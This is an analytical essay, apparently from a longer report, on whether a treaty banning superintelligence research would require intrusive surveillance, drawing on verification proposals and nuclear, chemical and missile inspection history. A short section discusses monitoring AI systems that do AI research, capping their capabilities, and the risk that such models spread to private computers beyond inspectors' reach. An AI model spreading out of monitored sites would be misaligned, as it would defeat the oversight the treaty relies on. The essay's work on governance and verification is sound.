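The research restrictions come closer to personal surveillance than anything else in the treaty. An inspector can count chips without learning much about their owner, but research consists mostly of what people think, write and tell their colleagues. To be confident that nobody is doing forbidden research, officials have to read people's work and sometimes question or watch them.

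### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty would restrict work on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build, and on methods for training outside monitored sites. It would also restrict the design of better AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general ability toward superintelligence.

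A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring, and it could change the definitions later. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each government would have an agency to stay in contact with people in neighboring fields, punish violations, and receive reports from anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the authorities could track their employment. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

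### Research on eight chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI studied whether hardware limits alone would restrain research. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

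The transformer's inventors trained it on eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 running at half speed could repeat all the training in their paper in about a day.

This finding supports the critics. Researchers could have developed about half of these innovations on half the hardware that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep unregistered, so officials who watched only large data centers would have missed that work.

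Barnett's estimates cover only the experiments that researchers published, and the failed attempts behind them probably took much more compute. He also could not study the methods that companies keep secret. The hardware used to develop innovations has roughly doubled in speed every year, and if that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big computers to find out which are worth using. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing work on that scale. But researchers may have used more hardware partly because they had more, and Barnett thinks they would waste less of it under a strict cap.

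### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms governments could use to check compliance. Eight would help find secret projects. Twelve apply to organizations that declare themselves high-risk, as today's AI companies would have to. Five concern the use of registered chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher does not say exactly which research an agreement should forbid.

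The table rearranges the mechanisms by intrusiveness, starting with the mildest.

| What officials would watch | Mechanisms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Whistleblower channels; public orders from leaders; education for researchers | 3 |
| Organizations' records, products and chips | Record-keeping; compliance statements signed by employees; tests for unexplained gains in ability; oversight of chip design tools; oversight of chip factories; allowing only approved models on chips; preventing AI that can do AI research; stopping its spread; securing algorithms and data | 9 |
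| The content of research | Registration of research plans; review before publication; AI review of code; review of training methods; review of training data; classification of what chips are doing | 6 |
| Researchers at work | Interviews; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces without personal devices | 4 |
| What people say and do more widely | Screening of AI users' prompts; search warrants; intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets; intelligence gathering to find unknown ones; polygraphs; stings | 6 |

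The mildest measures rely on people coming forward. Scher models payments to whistleblowers on an American program that gives people who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Record-keeping would cover meeting notes, code changes and computer use, and inspectors could ask to see the records. A company might also have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that nobody there was doing restricted research.

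Monitoring software on work devices is already common in companies and in government offices that handle secrets. Having outside inspectors oversee it would be new. In the strictest workplaces, researchers would leave their phones at the door and officials could check when they came and went.

The measures in the last row could affect people well beyond the AI companies. Software that screens prompts would check what users asked an AI model, what the model answered and which tools it used. Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, search financial records for chip rentals or hiring, and talk to researchers' acquaintances. Search warrants could cover homes as well as offices, since Scher refers only to properties, files and computers. He suggests that an international judge might have to approve the warrants, and cites the short-notice inspections in the chemical weapons treaty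 as another model. In a sting, officials would pretend to recruit for a secret project to catch researchers who agreed to join or chip owners willing to supply it.

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering highest for finding secret projects, and polygraphs and stings lowest. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraphs for all their staff, but Scher notes that scientists have not shown the tests to be reliable for screening. For declared organizations, he favors automated review of code and of what people ask AI models. He also values checking the methods used in large training runs, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done restricted research.

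The ranking is informal and based on privacy as well as effectiveness, but intelligence gathering and prompt screening, two of the most intrusive measures, are still among his favorites. If an agreement used only the less intrusive measures, governments would lose much of the assurance he thinks they need.

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards the mechanisms could be "misused by bad actors for purposes such as political repression", and could also suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower programs carry little of this risk, while some other measures would need extremely careful design. A further question is how such powers might grow once introduced.

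### Secret research and free speech in American law

Governments have restricted research before, and the United States is a useful test case because it protects speech unusually strongly. Its closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about how to make atomic weapons or their fuel is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless officials release it. This "born secret" rule, as lawyers call it, applies even to private citizens who have never seen a government document.

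The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order a patent applicant not to disclose, publish or even use an invention that affects national security. According to Scher and colleagues, officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography over the decades. The act would miss a good deal of AI research, because researchers can post a paper online or keep a method as a trade secret without applying for a patent.

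The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. It might have done so after 1979, when the political magazine The Progressive prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government answered that some of it was not, and that even public facts could become dangerous when combined.

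Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, but would not enable anyone to build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. He weighed the serious damage to press freedom from wrongly silencing the magazine against the risk that wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He barred publication of the technical parts under what he called an extremely narrow exception to the rule against censorship in advance.

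The order did not keep the information secret for long. Other newspapers published it, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

Advocates of a ban could use Warren's reasoning, since they also think a mistake that might kill everyone is worse than one people can correct later. But Warren assumed that people can always correct censorship, because dictators fall and legislatures repeal bad laws. Critics who fear totalitarian lock-in reject that assumption.

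Computer code is harder to classify than a magazine article, because it can explain an idea to a person and also make a machine carry it out. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to present it to other scientists. The State Department ruled that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need an export license for the code, a mathematical paper about it, and instructions he had written in plain English. Officials dropped the claim about the paper after he sued.

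In May 1999, an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two to one. Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a license for reasons as vague as foreign policy, could delay indefinitely by referring the application to the president, and never had to defend a refusal in court. Fletcher held that this system was unconstitutional, though she stressed that much software does not express ideas. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people want to use it rather than read it.

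Less than five months after the ruling, in September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The opinion therefore does not bind other courts. A lower court had also sided with Bernstein in 1997, and the Free Speech Center's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* describes that decision as still the leading one on encryption and free speech.

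A newer case gives programmers less protection. New Jersey restricts the distribution of files for 3D-printing guns, and the company Defense Distributed challenged the law. In February 2026 a unanimous appeals court upheld the dismissal of the challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, with an opinion by Judge Krause (2026). Capriel (2026), in *Challenge To 3D-Printed Gun Law Fails, 3rd Circ. Rules*, summarized the decision as holding that the Constitution does not protect the distribution of "purely functional code". According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court accepted that code can be protected speech but said the company had not shown that its files were expressive. A law journal article, *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), says the judges created a five-factor test for which code qualifies. In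 August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to rule that code that communicates something needs no further proof.

These decisions suggest that the United States could forbid some kinds of AI research far more easily than others. Running a banned training experiment looks like conduct, which governments routinely regulate. A finished model is billions of numbers that nobody can read as text, so a court might well call it functional. But a paper explaining a better training method is the kind of scientific expression Fletcher wanted to protect. If officials wanted to approve such papers before publication, courts would probably demand clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. A treaty division that could redefine restricted research whenever conditions changed would struggle to provide clear criteria. A treaty would not remove the problem, because American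 courts place the Constitution above treaties.

Many other countries have no courts that could enforce such limits. A government there could use the treaty as a pretext to arrest a scientist for publishing criticism of the rules, even if an American researcher could publish the same criticism freely.

### Whether AI research has a clear boundary

Congress could define nuclear secrets as information about atomic weapons, the materials in them and the energy those materials release. Hardly anyone outside a few government programs worked on bomb design. Restricted AI research can't be defined by subject in the same way, because the methods that improve a general-purpose model may also improve a medical one. These methods are also already common knowledge, and about 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course in machine learning.

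MIRI's exemption for specific applications would be difficult to apply. The transformer and byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into pieces that is also on Barnett's list, both came out of research on translating between languages. An official applying the exemption when they first appeared would probably have considered both harmless work on translation, but they became standard parts of large language models. To catch them, the official would have had to restrict research on translation or guess correctly what other people would do with it. Scher acknowledges that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult.

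Governments could ban specific experiments instead of whole subjects. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to guidelines that ruled out some genetic experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, while the rest of their field carried on. Inspectors could similarly check monitored training runs against MIRI's list of approved methods, without having to predict anything. The list would help much less with theoretical work and small experiments, where governments want to stop the idea itself.

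It therefore seems possible to define a ban that covers companies training the most capable models, but not to define exactly which other AI research it covers. Borderline research matters to critics of a ban because it determines how many people officials would monitor. Someone would have to examine this research to decide whether it is legal, so even people doing legal work would come under review.

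### How many researchers there are

Advocates reply that very few people can advance the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in publications about six leading models. They estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, since some companies don't publish lists of contributors. David Luan, who then led a research lab at Amazon, thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model.

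Wider definitions include far more people. About 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, roughly a million work for the most important hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

If officials had to monitor 50,000 researchers, they would be watching about one person in 160,000 worldwide. This is very different from Bostrom's Panopticon, and it is a strong reply to critics who say a ban would require watching everyone. Several million Americans already hold security clearances and accept background checks and limits on what they may publish.

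But those Americans chose jobs that gave them access to government secrets. Many AI researchers would be monitored because of what they already know, and resigning would not end it, since the treaty allows interviews with people who used to work on restricted topics. The small number of people monitored is also less reassuring about tyranny than about privacy, because political repression often falls on small groups. A government could use a list of monitored researchers to silence a few scientists it considered troublesome.

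Governments might need to do less monitoring if they paid AI researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite an international center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills.

### Letting software do the reading

Another reply is that people would see very little of what the monitoring collected. At a declared company, an AI could screen code, experiment logs and research documents. If it found an unfamiliar training algorithm, it would report the finding without showing inspectors the company's other secrets. A person would look more closely only when the software raised an alarm. This seems a modest intrusion for a few thousand engineers who know that their employer's code is under review.

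Screening prompts would affect far more people than the small number of AI researchers. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and software would have to scan everyone's questions to find the researchers'. If it checked a billion conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, human reviewers would receive 10,000 innocent conversations every day, some of them about illnesses, marriages or politics.

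AI companies already use software to screen what people type for forbidden uses, so adding AI research to the list would not be a large technical change. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything would be a bigger change. The screening would be much milder than Bostrom's freedom tags, because it would look for one activity and see only what people typed into an AI. But it would still be a form of mass personal surveillance, and ordinary users' privacy would depend on how accurate the software was and who could change its instructions.

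### When AI systems are the researchers

AI companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Officials would then mostly be monitoring programs in data centers. Few people object on moral or legal grounds to recording everything a program does, so monitoring data centers could replace much of the surveillance of researchers.

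That would not protect everyone's privacy, because somebody still has to tell the AI what to work on, and a record of its work would include those instructions. Automation also weakens the argument from small numbers. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, but Scher points out that it will need only the chips once AI can replace the experts. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on a home computer.

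He would therefore prefer to prevent anyone from building AI that can do this research. An agreement might require, for example, that computer code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data and that the model score poorly on tests of AI research. If such rules worked, the research would still depend on human experts, and officials would mainly have to monitor a small profession. If the rules failed, capable models could spread to private computers and continue the research there, and officials would have to search those computers for it.

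## Intrusive arms-control inspections and national sovereignty

Governments have let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret buildings for decades. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can cite this history to argue that strict monitoring requires neither a world government nor a police state, though critics can respond that governments have often expelled the inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. The United States and Russia used to inspect each other's missiles directly, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and later agreements.

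| Regime | Who inspects what | Whose consent | How often | What the host may hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA comprehensive safeguards | Agency staff check declared nuclear material | Each government signs, and can reject individual inspectors | Depends on the amount and type of material | Parts of a plant away from agreed measuring points |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Agency staff also check related sites, factories and research | A separate, optional signature | As needed, usually on 24 hours' notice | Trade secrets and designs useful for weapons |
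| Chemical weapons, routine | OPCW staff check declared chemical plants | Each government, by joining | At most 20 a year per country for ordinary plants | Business secrets unrelated to the treaty |
| Chemical weapons, challenge | OPCW staff check any site that another member names | Given in advance, with no right of refusal | Never so far | Papers, equipment and computer screens |
| INF Treaty | Americans and Soviets watched one missile plant each | Both governments | Continuously for 13 years | The inside of the factory |
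| New START | Americans and Russians counted long-range nuclear weapons | Both governments | Up to 18 visits a year each | Warhead designs, under covers |

### Nuclear accounting

The IAEA is much weaker than the authority proposed in the American Baruch Plan of 1946. That authority would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants, while the IAEA works more like an auditor. A government declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declared amounts with what they count, weigh and sample. They seal containers and leave cameras running so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

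In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field and covered over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is only about 40 inspectors at work worldwide on an average day. So few are enough because nuclear material is rare and many countries have little or none.

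The original system had a serious gap, because inspectors mostly checked what governments chose to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret bomb program, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. Governments that accept the Additional Protocol of 1997, which was created in response, must also report on uranium mines, on factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and on some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which may reveal that someone enriched uranium there years before.

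The IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, and few new countries are joining. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 137 states with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol at the end of 2024. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian summary of the agency's annual statement, put the number at 138 a year later, with 44 other states having only a safeguards agreement. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt are among those 44.

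The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared, because it was still assessing whether they had any secret activities. Nearly 30 years after governments agreed on the protocol, the agency can therefore vouch for the absence of a hidden program in well under half the countries it inspects.

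Nuclear safeguards have not made the inspected countries less free. Japan, Germany and Canada all accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol and have kept their elections, courts and private nuclear companies. Inspectors there deal with plant operators and officials, and have little reason to take an interest in anyone else.

Secrecy rules protect the operators of inspected facilities. Under one set of safeguards rules (IAEA, 2026), the agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any government, apart from limited reports to its board and to staff who need the information. But its confidential reports on Iran go to the board's 35 governments, and often reach journalists the same day. The agency's raw measurements are better protected. Still, an AI company that had to show inspectors a valuable training method would want to know how many governments would read the report.

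### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI because chemicals, like computers, have many ordinary uses. It covers 193 countries and thousands of commercial plants. Members declare plants that make certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making weapons.

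Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals can expect regular visits. For ordinary plants, the treaty limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such plants would get at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 would get at most 20, so the average plant in the larger group would be inspected about once every 50 years. Industry accepted the treaty partly because it is so undemanding. Inspections at this rate can deter a company from cheating, but they are unlikely to catch one that does.

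Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention were meant to cover sites that routine inspections miss. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block a frivolous request within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can then dispute the site's perimeter, but must let them inside it within 108 hours of their arrival.

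The host can still protect secrets once inspectors are inside, under a procedure called managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. In principle, this lets outsiders check a military base for nerve gas without learning much else about it.

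No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher notes in proposing similar short-notice searches for AI. None did so even when Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Governments may fear that a search would find nothing and embarrass them, expose their informants, or lead the accused country to demand a search in return. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but because it has never been used, it is weak evidence that governments would open their most secret sites at a rival's request.

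Managed access would also be harder to apply to AI. The chemical treaty lets inspected states log off their computers during an inspection. This hardly hinders an inspector looking for nerve gas, but one looking for a banned training run would need to know what those computers were doing.

### Inspectors at the missile plants

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In 1988 up to 30 American inspectors moved to Votkinsk, a Soviet factory city then closed to foreigners, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still building the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked very similar from the outside.

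Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory day and night and patrolled its perimeter. They could measure any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile and look inside as many as eight missile canisters a year. They could not enter the factory, but knowing what came out was enough. The United States and the Soviet Union both remained fully sovereign, and by 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

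Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored what left the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, much as some proposals would track AI chips leaving a chip factory. This is the best precedent for inspections between two hostile superpowers, but it also shows how narrow such arrangements can be. The right to inspect expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. A different company in a different city had designed that missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed it even if they had stayed.

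Under START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, American inspectors were stationed at Russia's Votkinsk missile plant until December 2009. Its successor, New START, had no resident inspectors. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year, up to ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads worked. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under New START.

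New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, complaining that Washington wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine had attacked, he claimed, with Western help. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year, without inspections, but President Trump called for a new treaty instead. In November Trump said he would discuss nuclear disarmament on a trip to China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. American satellites can still count Russian missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

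### Foreign inspectors and the American Constitution

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the Court agreed with him. But the Court also made such warrants easy to get, because the government does not have to suspect a particular business of anything as long as it chooses which businesses to inspect under a neutral plan.

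Congress built this distinction into the 1998 act that carries out the chemical weapons treaty. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can withhold for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing that the plant is subject to inspection and that they selected it neutrally. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Congress also barred the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining the visits, to keep chemical weapons inspections from becoming searches for other violations.

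The American solution protects citizens well, but it weakens the treaty. A foreign government's suspicion might not amount to probable cause, so an American judge could block an inspection that the treaty gives nobody the right to refuse. The treaty partly allows for this by letting hosts take account of their constitutional duties. But the act goes further and lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. If other countries claimed the same right, challenge inspections would become voluntary.

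A register of data centers and routine visits to them would fit easily into this system, but rules on customer records would need more care. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Cloud companies could make the same argument about their customer lists. The Court has exempted some closely regulated trades, such as selling guns and liquor, from the usual warrant rule, but it said in *Patel* that it had recognized only four.

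Looking for hidden chips would raise a different problem, which is when inspectors need a warrant. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let officials photograph a chemical plant from the air without one. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police needed a warrant to aim a heat sensor at a house to detect lamps they suspected a man of using to grow marijuana. American inspectors could therefore look for large data centers from the air quite freely, but would need evidence against a particular person before scanning a home for the heat of a few chips.

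*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerned the treaty's effect on ordinary people. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. She spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons act, which defined a weapon broadly enough to include almost any harmful chemical. All nine justices sided with Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly made the act cover purely local crimes, and so avoided deciding how far a treaty can expand federal power.

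An AI treaty could lead to similar overreach, since a broad legal definition of dangerous AI might cover a student's project. *Bond* suggests that American courts would read such a law narrowly unless Congress clearly intended a broader reach. But a judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison, and she had to fight her case for years before she won.

### Biology and Iraq

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Negotiators spent more than six years drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said the protocol would not detect cheating and would put biodefense work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

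Their first argument was partly right. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence within hours. Inspectors could see everything in the building and still not know what the staff intended. AI research has this problem too, and Scher thinks it would be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs that leave much physical trace. The second argument shows that even a democracy with little to hide may prefer an unverified ban to admitting foreign inspectors.

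After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council imposed inspections on it through a special commission, UNSCOM, whose inspectors could go anywhere without warning. They destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 they forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological ones. This was the most intrusive inspection regime of modern times, and it worked better than most people realized. But it depended on a lost war, sanctions and the threat of bombing, so it is weak evidence of what independent countries would accept.

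In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the equipment of UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq, to listen to Iraqi military communications without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, and the reports damaged the reputation of inspectors in general. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were employed by the UN, not lent by governments. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would use American and Chinese inspectors and support each country's own information gathering, so both governments would have to assume that some of the other's inspectors were spies.

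Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. In January 2003 they searched the homes of two scientists and took about 3,000 pages on enriching uranium with lasers. The papers added little to what the inspectors already knew. The searches show how easily an inspection can move from factories into people's private lives when inspectors are looking for knowledge rather than equipment. The inspectors had found no active weapons program when the United States invaded that March, and the invading forces found none afterward.

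### Iran since 2025

War can halt inspections, as it did in Iran in 2025. On 12 June, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the visit never took place, according to Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began (IAEA, 2025). The United States bombed three nuclear sites in Iran on 22 June.

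Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that before the war, the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of such material within a month, and it told Iran as early as July 2025 that a check was overdue (IAEA, 2026). By November 2026, the agency had not verified the uranium for 17 months.

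Inspectors lost access gradually. In November 2025 IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. In February 2026 Iran wrote that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026), but the agency held that nothing could suspend them. A second war began on 28 February. An interim peace accord in June was supposed to let inspectors in, but Tehran kept the main sites closed. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November meeting. They have never seen the Isfahan enrichment plant, and the agency wrote in its report that month that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment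 plant, its report says*, 2026).

Iran accused the IAEA of helping its attackers. The National (2025) reported that Grossi, the agency's head, vigorously rejected this and said nobody could believe that one of its reports would set off a military attack. But Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), pointed out in *On the NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the bombing of Iran's inspected sites started one day after the IAEA board's resolution. Other governments will have noticed the same sequence, whatever caused it. If a country tells inspectors exactly where its most valuable equipment is, anyone who reads their reports can find out too.

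Iran's critics reply that the danger is an excuse. According to The Jerusalem Post, Grossi noted that his inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, which he considered a worse war zone. Iran now says it will admit inspectors to the damaged sites only after the war ends permanently and its other conditions are met. The board referred the matter to the Security Council in September 2026, Weiss reported. When Grossi briefed the council in October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda.

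### How well the comparison fits AI

These regimes are good evidence that inspecting facilities does not require a world government. The inspected states kept their armies, courts and foreign policies, and the democracies among them stayed democratic. The main reason is that governments agreed to the inspections and could end them. North Korea, for example, refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

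That freedom also makes the precedent less useful to advocates of a ban. The world has survived North Korea's bomb, but if advocates are right about the danger, it might not survive even one government expelling its inspectors and building superintelligence. Advocates could threaten such a government with sanctions or force, as Scher and colleagues propose, but enforcement would then look more like what happened to Iraq than like the voluntary inspections in Japan.

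Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation. Turning enriched uranium into a bomb takes weeks or months, which is why the IAEA can set itself a one-month deadline for detecting a diversion. A chemical challenge inspection can take five days from first notice to entry, long enough for 10,000 H100s to complete four training runs of the largest size that MIRI's treaty would allow. By then the owner could have erased every record of what the chips had done, whereas uranium dust would still be on the walls of a nuclear site. Permanent inspectors or tamper-proof instruments would help, as they did at Votkinsk, but only at sites the inspectors already knew about.

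The number of sites to inspect depends on how large a computer must be to require inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined government could spread a training run over sites with as few as 5,000 chips each. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents in groups of that size, inspectors would have 4,000 sites to cover, about three times as many as the IAEA covers now. That would require a large but otherwise ordinary agency. In groups of 16, the same chips would fill 1.25 million sites, and no inspectorate has ever attempted anything similar.

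Inspecting data centers can also reveal more than inspecting uranium, because data centers hold private records. Devices that only count operations would solve much of this problem, and rivals have agreed before on ways to limit what inspectors see, such as the covers placed over warheads under New START. But a cover is a piece of cloth or metal that both sides can examine, and neither side could be as sure that a monitoring chip had no hidden functions.

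The nuclear regime is also a poor model for inspecting the most powerful countries. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France let the IAEA inspect only selected civilian facilities, and can withdraw material from its supervision. Nearly all other countries have to declare all their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs. With AI, the United States and China have most of what inspectors would need to see, so an agreement that exempted as much as the nuclear one does would be almost useless. The two countries would have to accept mutual inspections like those the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987, and the inspections would have to cover intelligence agencies' data centers as well as commercial ones. If they exempted those sites while sending inspectors to universities in Brazil or India, other governments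 would have good reason to suspect that the ban was a way to keep the technology for themselves.

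## Who would hold the enforcement power

Inspectors can report that a country is breaking an agreement, but someone else has to make the country stop. The objection's third premise is that enforcement requires concentrated power, perhaps even a world government.

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that regulating powerful AI would in effect require a world government, even if the regulator only decided who could build the AI and hardly limited what it could do. He writes that today's global regulators can mostly only scold or nudge governments, while a regulator of powerful AI would have to force them to comply, and force more of them as the technology got cheaper. He allows that a bad enough problem can justify a risky remedy. But he expects this one to work poorly, because regulation has done best against harms that people have already seen, in fields that change slowly.

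The UN Security Council already has some of the power Hanson describes. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions or authorize military force. It has used these powers against Iraq and North Korea, but its five permanent members can veto any measure against themselves. Hanson is therefore right about the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, because no institution can compel them. The Security Council also shows that an authority can be strong on one subject without governing people's lives, since it collects no taxes and runs no police force. An authority that could compel every state, but only on AI, would be a world government in a much narrower sense than most people fear, as long as its mandate didn't expand.

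### Four ways to divide the power

| Arrangement | Who could abuse the power | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty that governments carry out themselves, with mutual inspection | Each government, mainly against its own people | Its courts and voters; other members can protest or leave |
| An international agency | The agency's head and the governments that control its board | Members, by refusing access or money |
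| Joint control by the United States and China | The two governments acting together | Either of them, with a veto |
| One dominant state | Its leaders | Only its own people and institutions |

The INF Treaty was an arrangement of the first kind. Neither superpower could give the other orders, and when the United States decided that Russia was cheating, it could only complain, retaliate or leave. Such a treaty creates no new ruler, but it works only while the main powers want it to.

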